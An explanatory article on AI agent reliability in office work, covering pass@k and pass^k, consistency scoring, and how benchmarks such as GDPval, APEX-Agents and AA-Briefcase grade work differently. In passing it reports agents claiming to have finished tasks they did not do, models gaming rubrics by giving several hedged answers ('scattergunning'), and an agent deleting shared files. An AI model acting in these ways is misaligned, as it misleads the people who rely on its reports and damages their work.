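# The reliability of AI agents on open-ended knowledge work, and how benchmarks should inform deployment

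## What reliability means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as files, email or a browser. Companies and private users now give agents whole office tasks, such as updating a report, checking a bill or reconciling accounts. Reliability is the degree to which they can count on the result. An agent that produces a correct report one day may produce a wrong one the next from the same files. It may also make mistakes when someone words the request differently, or finish the report but damage the spreadsheet it was based on.

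Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system does its intended job without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents do not yet fit this definition. There is no agreement on whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right answer by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and requests that an agent will meet, and the software and data around it keep changing. Researchers therefore use several narrower measures, most of which start from a test in which an agent does a set of tasks and a person or a program grades the results.

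### From request to grade

Suppose a finance manager writes to an AI agent, "Reconcile the March supplier invoices against our payments and tell me what we still owe." The invoices are attachments in a shared mailbox, the payments are in a spreadsheet from the bank, and a second spreadsheet lists the suppliers. This example is invented, but published tests include similar tasks. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a manager wants Excel workpapers covering customer deposits, card payments and vendor credits, and the agent starts with 35 files, including a memo that notes missing evidence. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) includes eight office tasks on reconciliation and back-office operations.

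A language model can open a mailbox only through the software around it, called the harness. The harness gives the model its tools, instructions and memory, and carries out the actions the model proposes. For example, the model proposes a search of the mailbox, the harness runs it and returns the messages, and the model then proposes opening an attachment. This continues until the model has written a reconciliation sheet and a short note. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes this loop and counts the model and the harness together as the agent. By this definition, the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

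A run is one attempt at one task. Its outcome is the state of the files and records at the end, which may differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may contain no reservation. Similarly, an agent could tell the finance manager that every invoice matches when its spreadsheet omits four of them.

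A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with its starting materials and a method of grading, on which researchers compare agents. Where only one end state is right, a program can do the grading. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, compared the database at the end of each run with the correct one and checked that the agent had given the customer the necessary information. Reports and workpapers rarely allow so simple a comparison, so test designers write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. For the March invoices it might have five:

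- the sheet lists every invoice;
- an invoice that a supplier sent twice appears once;
- the total owed is correct;
- the note mentions the invoice that has no matching order;
- the original files are unchanged.

Under all-or-nothing grading, a run passes only if it meets every criterion. A run that meets four of five criteria gets the same grade as one that produces nothing.

Human graders are slow and expensive, so a second language model, the judge model, often grades the work on each criterion. Judge models also make mistakes. For *ShellBench*, a test of 100 everyday assistant tasks, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) asked people to grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. The people agreed with the judge on 89.9% of the 278 decisions for which the human grades gave a clear answer. They confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails.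 Under all-or-nothing grading, one mistaken fail is enough to fail the whole run. In a separate check, the judge graded the same unchanged work repeatedly and gave six of 40 submissions both a pass and a fail, so some of an agent's apparent unreliability comes from the judge.

### Why office work is open-ended

Xu and colleagues use the term "work openness" for how much an agent must find out during the task rather than being given with the request. A question about a supplied passage is at the closed end of the scale. The invoice task is well towards the open end, because the manager's one sentence leaves out a lot, including part-paid invoices, exchange rates, and whether the agent may write to suppliers. In the test by Koc and colleagues, the median request is 43 words long and the median workspace holds 188 files. An agent may also have to find out what it is allowed to do. In a banking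 task described in the survey, it must look up a policy and a card's status to learn that a security hold forbids unlocking the card. In another task, new budget limits arrive in a team chat after the work has started.

The sources an agent uses also disagree with one another. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), which describes an invoice-processing system, lists common problems in matching invoices to recorded expenses: supplier names that vary between documents, payments split across periods, and gaps between invoice and payment dates. An agent that relies on the wrong record can waste money. On a freight reconciliation task, Koc and colleagues found that 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

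Finally, a task may have several acceptable results. Two competent accountants would lay out the reconciliation differently, and one might put disputed invoices on a separate sheet. Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by writing each request so that only one final database could be right. Anthropic recommends using tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and stating everything the grader checks in the task description. With open-ended work, someone still has to decide which shortcomings count as failure, and that decision can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Koc and colleagues asked agents to pick a restaurant for a group from conflicting records and to name the files that settled the choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent did not name the required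 files. The success rate was 98% for a guest who needs only the right restaurant, but 29% for an auditor who also needs the supporting files. Differences in what counts as failure are one reason tests of office work disagree.

### Three ways to count success

Pass or fail results from individual runs can be combined in more than one way. The example below uses four invented office tasks with three runs each.

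| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the supplier list | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| Match invoices to payments | pass | fail | pass | 2 of 3 |
| Find duplicate payments | fail | fail | pass | 1 of 3 |
| Draft the month-end memo | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 3 |

Pass@1 is the share of single runs that pass. Six of the twelve runs passed, so pass@1 is 50%. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs passes. Three of the four tasks have at least one pass, so pass@3 is 75%. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share of tasks on which all k runs pass. Only the supplier list passed on all three runs, so pass^3 is 25%.

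Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, also give formulas for when k is smaller than the number of runs. If a task has n runs of which c pass, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then the task contributes C(c, k) / C(n, k) to pass^k and 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) to pass@k. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. When k = 2, the invoice-matching task's three runs form three pairs. Both runs passed in one of those pairs, so the task contributes one third to pass^2. The supplier list contributes 1 and the other two tasks contribute 0, so pass^2, the average over the four tasks, is one third. The same method gives two thirds for pass@2.

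The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on how the agent's output will be used. Yao and colleagues point out that pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick a working solution from many attempts. An agent handling a refund request gets one attempt, and it should give the next customer with the same case the same answer, so they proposed pass^k for work of that kind. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. It also cautions that pass^k is an average over tasks, so an updated agent can improve on some tasks and get worse on others without a change in the score.

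### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

Two hypothetical agents each do ten monthly finance jobs. The first always gets the same eight right and the same two wrong, say the ones with foreign-currency invoices, and the manager knows this. The second has an 80% chance of getting each job right every month.

| Score | Agent with fixed failures | Agent with random failures |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
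| pass@3 | 80% | 99.2% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 51.2% |
| pass^10 | 80% | 10.7% |

These agents get the same score on a benchmark that reports only average success, but they leave the manager with different amounts of work. If the failures are fixed, she does the two foreign-currency jobs herself and gives the agent the other eight. If the failures are random, any of the ten jobs may be wrong, so she has to check them all. The chance that all ten are right in a given month is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast between an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, which developers can debug and keep away from the agent, and one that fails on a different set each time. Their score for consistency of outcome is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. The score is 1 for fixed failures and 0.36 for random failures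 with an 80% success rate on every task.

That score should be read alongside accuracy, since an agent that always fails also gets 1. Fixed failures are an advantage mainly when someone knows about them. If nobody has noticed the trouble with foreign currency, the agent makes the same mistake every month, and running the job three times produces three wrong sheets that agree with one another. Random failures are fairly harmless when the output is easy to check, because running the job three times and keeping a version that passes gives a success rate of 99.2%. Reconciliation is harder to check, because confirming the total means redoing much of the work.

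Real agents fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in the test by Koc and colleagues, with a pass@1 of 62.5%. If its chance of success had been 62.5% on every task, it would have passed all three runs on about 24% of tasks and at least one run on about 95%. It actually passed all three on 48.8% and at least one on 75.1%, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. It passed every run on roughly half the tasks, failed every run on a quarter, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter or so, with the same model, harness and settings each time.

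### Four questions from safety engineering

A manager would want to know more than an agent's pattern of passes and fails. *New Paper*, a plain-language account by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of their research, distinguishes accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns the nature of those failures. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems and found four concerns that recur under different names. They later tested 15 models along these lines.

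An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when the same task runs again under the same conditions. An agent that fails at random is not consistent. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and nuclear standards require a reactor's safety systems to act reproducibly and within tight time limits, so good behaviour on average does not satisfy either.

An agent is robust if its performance holds when the wording, tools or surroundings change but the task does not. For example, the manager might write "check what we still owe for March" instead, or the bank might reorder the columns in its spreadsheet. An agent can be perfectly consistent on the original request and still do worse after changes like these. Aircraft equipment goes through separate robustness tests, which cover extreme temperatures, vibration, lightning and electromagnetic interference.

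An agent is predictable if people can tell beforehand which runs are likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways in which a plant can fail and estimate the probability of each. For an agent, the nearest equivalent so far is its own stated confidence, and predictability has two parts. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the agent is right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that processes 70% of invoices correctly and reports 70% confidence on every one is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which invoices to check.

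The fourth concern is how much harm a failure does, which Rabanser and colleagues call "safety". This is distinct from how often failures occur. They describe two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time, but one occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Aviation certification classes each hazard from minor to catastrophic and allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear risk assessment estimates the probability of an accident and the radiation doses, health effects and economic losses it would cause. The study keeps the safety score out of its overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look fine in an average.

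Engineering fields treat these qualities separately because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. An aircraft maker cannot make up for instruments that fail in lightning by showing that its software is deterministic. It is less certain that there should be exactly four qualities. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep all four and add recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether they can audit and constrain the agent's decisions over time). They also insist that any claim of reliability specify what counts as failure, the conditions under which the claim holds, and the evidence for it. By that standard, "this agent is 80% reliable" is incomplete. More of a quality is not always better. Rabanser and colleagues grant that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time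 would be consistent but useless.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make all this unnecessary, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition and has no failures to predict. They deny that this helps with agents that are far from perfect. In their plain-language account, they estimate that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the nature of its failures stopped mattering. That range is their judgement, not a measurement, and a lower figure would surely do for low-stakes work. But Astra's 62.5% is far below what either kind of work would need, even allowing for a strict rubric and a fallible judge.

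## Why tests of office work give different verdicts

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs in the test by Koc and colleagues, but its scores on other tests of professional work are very different. Snorkel AI's leaderboard page *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* (November 2026) lists the model's scores as 42.6% on that exam and 15.8% on a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it passed all four runs on 56.3% of tasks in banking, consulting and law. The tests differ in how researchers chose the tasks, how much of the necessary information they gave the agents, and what they counted as success.

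TheAgentCompany (2024), an early test of this kind, put agents to work in a simulated software company, but the models it tested are now long out of date. The figures in the table below come from four newer tests.

### Four tests and their scores

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 largely digital occupations with high total wages, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Experts with an average of 14 years in those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. A typical task would take a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked a set of unlabelled deliverables, some by people and some by AI. A single comparison took over an hour. The score is the share of AI deliverables that the experts judged at least as good as the human one.

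Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, built the APEX-Agents benchmark by having professionals act out whole projects. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 projects, playing partners, associates and clients. The projects produced an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do only by using those files. One task is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a separate set of accounts. A judge model grades each run against a rubric of about four criteria, and the run passes only if it meets them all. To check that the tasks were feasible, experts who had not written them did 96 from scratch. They found minor problems in about one in ten, and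 Mercor then made similar corrections across the rest.

AA-Briefcase has fewer tasks and much more material. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four projects that each span several weeks, in fields such as product management and corporate strategy. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict one another. Agents have to produce financial models, board presentations and similar documents. They start each task without their earlier submissions, so their mistakes don't carry over from one task to the next. Each deliverable gets a rubric grade and two comparisons with another model's submission, one on analysis and one on presentation. Artificial Analysis combines all three into an Elo rating, a system from chess in which players raise their ratings by beating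 others. Elo ratings rank the models against one another but don't show whether any model's work was good enough to use.

The fourth test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of California, Berkeley. The team worked with more than 250 industry experts on over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields drawn from the US government's classification of occupations. Sun told a reporter that the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027 (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, July 2026). Programs grade the work by comparing it with a hidden reference, without a judge model. GPT-5.5 had the highest score at launch, 24.0% (The Executive Brief, *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*).

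| Test | Tasks and materials | Grading rule | Best score at launch | Latest leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 expert-graded tasks, about two reference files each | Experts compare AI and human work blind | 47.6% of deliverables as good as the human one or better, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | First place among models on a version with no human baseline score, Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) |
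| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks, 240 since September 2026; 166 files per project at launch | Run must meet every criterion | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash (January 2026) | 82.4%, Gemini 4 Argon (autumn 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks, hundreds of files each | Rubric, plus comparisons between models | Every criterion met on 3% of tasks, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Elo rating of 1811, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (December 2026) |
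| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,000 tasks, 122 of them public in November 2026 | Program checks the full result against a reference | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 (mid-2026) | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) |

In two rows, the launch score and the latest score measure different things. The 47.6% for GDPval came from human graders, while the later ranking, reported in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, comes from Artificial Analysis' own version of the test, which rates models by Elo. The 3% for AA-Briefcase is the share of tasks that Claude Fable 5 fully solved in June. Several newer models now rank above the June leaders. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* has Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied at the top, followed by Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Their Elo ratings cannot be converted into a share of tasks fully solved, so it would be wrong to quote 3% as the current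 state of the art.

The increase on APEX-Agents from 24.0% to 82.4% in less than a year is partly due to changes in the test. Bennett and colleagues cut the test to 240 tasks, had experts audit them three times, and added missing information to the project files so that each task had one right answer. They acknowledge that clearer tasks raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test in September with a pass@1 of 68.6%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later reported 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It does not name the measure, but it also lists Fable 5.1 at 68.6%, which suggests that both figures are pass@1.

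Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* also changed, from 147 public tasks on its first leaderboard to a revised set of 122. Astra's pass rate rose from 34.2% to 42.6%, with OpenAI's Codex as the harness both times. Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 38.2% to 43.4%, also in an unchanged harness. Most of these gains presumably come from the new set of tasks, since the models were nominally the same.

Even the same tasks can give different scores when another organisation runs them. In November 2026, Qwen4 Max led Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, an independent implementation of APEX-Agents, with 59.1%. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, also ran APEX-Agents tasks in its own harness. It warns against comparing its scores directly with Mercor's, because Mercor sets models to their maximum reasoning effort and uses a later version of the software.

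### How researchers chose the tasks

Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam when the benchmark launched, but it met every criterion on only 3% of AA-Briefcase tasks. Both results date from mid-2026, so progress between model generations cannot explain the gap.

The two tests give different verdicts partly because they sample different work. Of the 122 public tasks in Agents' Last Exam v1.1, 19 are in business and finance and two are in law. Others involve laying out a circuit board, mapping structures in brain scans or producing visual effects. The report that agents complete one task in four was accurate for this mixture, but it is weak evidence about invoices and board papers. The overall figure also depends on how many hard tasks the set contains. Sun and colleagues sort tasks into three difficulty tiers, and the average agent fully passed fewer than 1% of tasks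 in the hardest tier.

APEX-Agents selected tasks partly for difficulty. While writing tasks, the professionals could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response to the results, which Vidgen and colleagues describe as iterating "adversarially". This is a sensible way to build a test that leaves room for improvement, but tasks adjusted to defeat current agents are not a random sample of a banker's week. The 24.0% at launch therefore does not mean that agents could do only a quarter of a banker's work. GDPval's wage-based selection gives a better idea of ordinary tasks, and experts rated the difficulty of its tasks at a middling 3.3 out of 5. But it leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, conversations with colleagues or a company's own software, which takes up much of the day in many offices.

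The kind of output a test requires also affects its results. Most APEX-Agents tasks end in a written reply (422 of the original 480 and, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, 206 of the revised 240). Gemini 3 Flash did 4.9 percentage points worse when it had to create or edit a file. AA-Briefcase tasks require deliverables such as presentations, which can have the right figures and still be unfit to show a board.

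Two tests in the same profession can also give different results. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.7% on corporate law in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. The same model scored 46.0% on SnorkelLegal, a test of legal workflows on Snorkel AI's leaderboards. It ranked first on both, but a law firm could reach different estimates of its ability depending on which test it read.

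*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares the tasks in agent benchmarks with US employment and pay, and finds that tasks across the field are overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics, mainly programming. Management is underrepresented, although it is highly paid and much of it happens on computers. The study attributes this to convenience, because researchers favour work that they can describe in a short instruction and check easily. The four tests above were partly attempts to correct this bias, but the exam from Berkeley still needs tasks whose results a program can verify, so a memo that persuades a reluctant client would be hard to include.

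### How much context the agent received

The tests also differ in how much information an agent must find for itself. A GDPval request contains the full context of the task and comes with an average of about two reference files. An APEX-Agents request is short, and the agent must find what it needs in a whole project's files, without searching the web or asking anyone for clarification. A single AA-Briefcase task comes with hundreds of files, and some requirements appear only in an email or a chat thread.

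Best scores at launch fell in the same order, from 47.6% to 24.0% to 3%, even though each newer test was run on stronger models. This is consistent with missing context making tasks harder, but doesn't prove it, because the grading rules also became stricter and the tasks were different.

In a more direct experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval requests to leave out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new requests were on average 42% as long as the originals. Human experts graded GPT-5's work on both versions, and the model did worse on the short ones, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The experiment covered only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken, but it changed only the information given to the agent, not the underlying work.

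Results from AA-Briefcase are consistent with this. For every rubric check, Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files a model would have to read to pass. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the request, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Checks that draw on many files may also be harder for other reasons, so the search for information may not account for all of the 15-point drop.

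Agents sometimes fail to look for information they need. In the revised APEX-Agents, the correct way to do a calculation may appear in a colleague's email, and the agent's instructions mention that project files and messages can contain such information. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, even though Kimi K3 gained more from searching than any other model. A test that stated the method in the request would have hidden this weakness. Such a test would suit a manager who always gives complete instructions, but few managers do.

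### One report, three grades

Suppose the finance manager asks an agent for a report on whether to renew a contract with a freight company. The agent's report is well organised, compares three alternative suppliers and recommends renewal. But it overlooks an email announcing a fuel surcharge from July, so its estimate of next year's cost is too low. The report fails one of the rubric's ten criteria because of this error and meets the other nine.

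The report scores 90% when graded by the share of criteria it meets, but it fails under all-or-nothing grading. In a test of expert preference, three experts compare it with a human analyst's report without knowing which is which. The analyst found the surcharge but compared only one alternative, and the analyst's report is hard to follow. Two experts prefer the agent's report and one prefers the analyst's, so the agent wins two of the three comparisons.

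Each of these grades is calculated correctly. The share of criteria met indicates roughly how much of the report the manager could keep if she planned to revise it. All-or-nothing grading is closer to what she needs if she intends to forward the report unread, at least when the surcharge could change the decision. The preference grade is relevant if she is choosing between the agent and that analyst, but it would change if a better analyst wrote the competing report, even if the agent's report stayed the same. Whether it is fair to fail a report for one omission depends on the omission's consequences, which the later discussion of strict grading covers.

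Preference grades can also make work look better or worse than it is. When GPT-5's deliverables lost to human ones in GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts how bad the losing work was. The new experts most often called it acceptable but weaker. They judged it better than the human version in about 23% of ratings and unfit for use or worse in about 29%, so losing work was often usable. Work can also win despite errors, because the experts weigh style and layout alongside accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and was especially good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly. Two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the grades may also partly reflect taste.

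AA-Briefcase scores correctness with a rubric and appearance in a separate comparison. In results from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led on the rubric and on analysis but not on presentation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A single preference vote would have hidden this difference by combining all three.

### What happens when every criterion must be met

All-or-nothing scores fall as rubrics get longer. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it passes a task with four criteria 66% of the time, a task with ten 35% of the time, and a task with twenty 12% of the time. Two tests can therefore report very different pass rates for equally good work if one test's designers divide the same requirements into more criteria.

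In practice, however, an agent's missed criteria tend to fall in the same runs, which narrows the gap between requiring every criterion and giving partial credit. Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task when APEX-Agents launched. If the criteria it met had been spread at random, it would have passed little more than a tenth of its runs, even allowing for the 171 tasks with only one or two criteria. It actually passed 24.0%. It scored zero on 40.3% of runs and hit the step limit on another 3.2%. The two grading rules give different results only for the remaining runs, about a third of the total, which earned partial credit.

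The scoring rule can change how models rank as well as how high they score. On Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol with a pass rate of 30.3%, slightly ahead of MiniMax M3.1 Flash in the same harness at 29.5%. With partial credit, MiniMax M3.1 Flash leads by 58.9% to 48.4%. Buyers who want finished work could reasonably choose a different model from buyers who want a useful first draft.

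In July 2026, Mercor discovered another weakness in rubrics. Its criteria checked only whether the correct information was present, so a model could raise its score by giving several answers to a question that had one. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning". A banker who did this might submit one set of valuation figures based on the mean and another based on the median, leaving the client to choose. Mercor withheld or removed the scores of models that did this, then rewrote the instructions and trained its judge to give hedged answers zero. Some older models lost over 20% on pass@1 under the new judge, while most of the newest lost nothing. The stricter judge also wrongly failed more correct answers (8.0%, up from 5.3%). Artificial Analysis addresses a related problem in its version of a legal test by giving no credit to a document that contains a significant invented fact, even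 if it meets every criterion.

Finally, tests differ in how many runs they count. On the original APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash passed at least once in eight attempts on 36.7% of tasks, and passed all eight on 13.4%. Most of the headline figures above are for single runs. For AA-AnalystAgent, a test of 80 data-analysis tasks, Artificial Analysis instead reports pass^5, which requires success on all five runs, so its scores look low beside single-run (pass@1) scores from other tests.

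### How strong and weak models fail

Low scores can reflect different kinds of failure. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models most often failed by missing relevant files, submitting unusable documents, or submitting nothing. Stronger models usually submitted usable work but missed some requirements, both in the request itself and scattered among the files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the stronger models as failing "more quietly". Models at every level commonly made formatting errors and produced wrong or incomplete analysis.

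Artificial Analysis calculated these proportions separately for strong, middling and weak models, so they show which errors are most common in each group, not how many errors each group makes. The groups are defined by the share of rubric checks a model passes, so the strong models made fewer errors overall. But a model needs to pass only 30% of the checks to count as strong.

The strongest models also checked the appearance of their work more often. Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its files about 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 about 12 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so only about once in ten tasks, so it often submitted files it had never looked at. Patwardhan and colleagues found evidence that such checks help. When they told GPT-5 to inspect its deliverables and correct the layout, it did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting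 errors fell from 86% to 64%.

Someone who checks only the finished page can spot a chart that runs off the edge, but not an email that the agent never opened. An empty file from a weaker model would have been obvious, but the report that leaves out the fuel surcharge looks complete, and the manager would have to go back to the mailbox to find the omission.

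## Repeated runs, reworded requests and different software

An agent that leaves the fuel surcharge out of a report on Monday might include it on Tuesday, working from the same files. It might also have caught the surcharge if the manager had worded her request differently, or if her company had bought the same model in another product. If a benchmark runs each task only once, with one wording and one harness, its results can't show whether a failure came from one of these causes or from a lasting gap in the agent's ability. To separate them, Rabanser and colleagues repeated and reworded tasks, and Koc and colleagues repeated tasks in five harnesses.

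### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The older ones included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of these now have successors.

The Princeton team used two existing benchmarks, with one harness for each. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The team ran 165 of them, at three levels of difficulty. τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, tests customer service. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each task therefore accounts for almost four percentage points of the score.

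Every agent did each task five times. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each request, and the agents worked from those too. In other runs, the team made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data the tools returned.

An overall reliability score, from 0 to 1, averages the results for consistency, robustness and predictability. Across 24 months of model releases, the score rose slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but say that differences in difficulty or procedure may also have contributed.

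The way the overall score is calculated explains some of the slow growth. Consistency is an average of three measures: whether the agent succeeds or fails at a task each time, whether it takes similar steps, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. The first is probably what a manager cares about most, but it makes up only one ninth of the overall score. Robustness to tool failures and to changed data formats makes up another two ninths, and most models had little room to improve because they were already near the maximum on both.

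The result for outcomes is better evidence. All the models had low outcome consistency, and the newest did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks.

### How the consistency score works

The consistency score introduced earlier averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that passed. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the runs pass. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

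| Passes in five runs | p | Consistency, (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The consistency score falls steeply when results vary between runs. In five runs each of three tasks, an agent that passes one task five times, another four times and the third three times has a success rate of 80% but a consistency of (1 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.47. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts and denies it on two. That agent would score 0.04 on the task.

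An agent that passes or fails a task on the toss of a fair coin has a true p of 0.5, so it should score 0. But five runs can't split evenly, so it always scores above 0. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of passes and failures, two are all passes or all failures and score 1, ten split four to one and score 0.36, and twenty split three to two and score 0.04. The average is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2, so an agent whose results are pure chance appears slightly consistent.

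The same thing happens, less strongly, to any agent that fails at random. If an agent's true score on a task is s, then n runs give on average s + (1 − s)/n. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt has a true score of 0.36, but five runs give it about 0.49. Multiplying a five-run score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 removes the excess, which lowers 0.2 to 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. The correction lowers low scores most, so it would strengthen the finding that consistency is poor. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier preprint, so a formula quoted from an early version may be wrong.

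Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The Princeton team attributes this to larger models having several ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs vary more. Some of the effect may also come from the formula, which gives full marks when a model fails a task every time, as weak models do on more tasks.

The agents' methods varied between runs, as did their results. They tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Asked to add input checks to a login form, for example, a coding agent might edit the form first on one run and write the tests first on another. This variation can be harmless, or even useful if the usual approach isn't available, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit. The amount of computation also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, and for most models it became less predictable as the tasks got harder.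 A company could therefore have trouble budgeting for an agent even if the agent's answers never changed.

### Why identical requests give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, yet the same request often produces different text from one run to the next.

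One reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds a second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the servers are, and it can change the order of the additions. The way the chip schedules its calculations can also change the order.

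The resulting differences are tiny and change which token is chosen only when two tokens have almost the same score. A different word may not matter in a chatbot's answer, but an agent acts on what it writes. If it searches a mailbox for "surcharge" on one run and "freight costs" on the next, it may open different emails and base the rest of its work on them. On GAIA, web pages may also have changed between runs.

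Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that random sampling would not add to the variation they measured. They could not do this for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, because providers do not let users change the temperature of those models. Some of the variation in reasoning models may therefore come from random sampling at their default settings. This complicates the comparison over time, since several of the newer models are reasoning models and the oldest are not. Reasoning models were still generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning, but their reliability rose by less than their accuracy. Testing at zero temperature may also overstate the reliability of the other models in practice, because people who deploy an agent sometimes choose a higher temperature to get better answers.

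### One hundred everyday tasks

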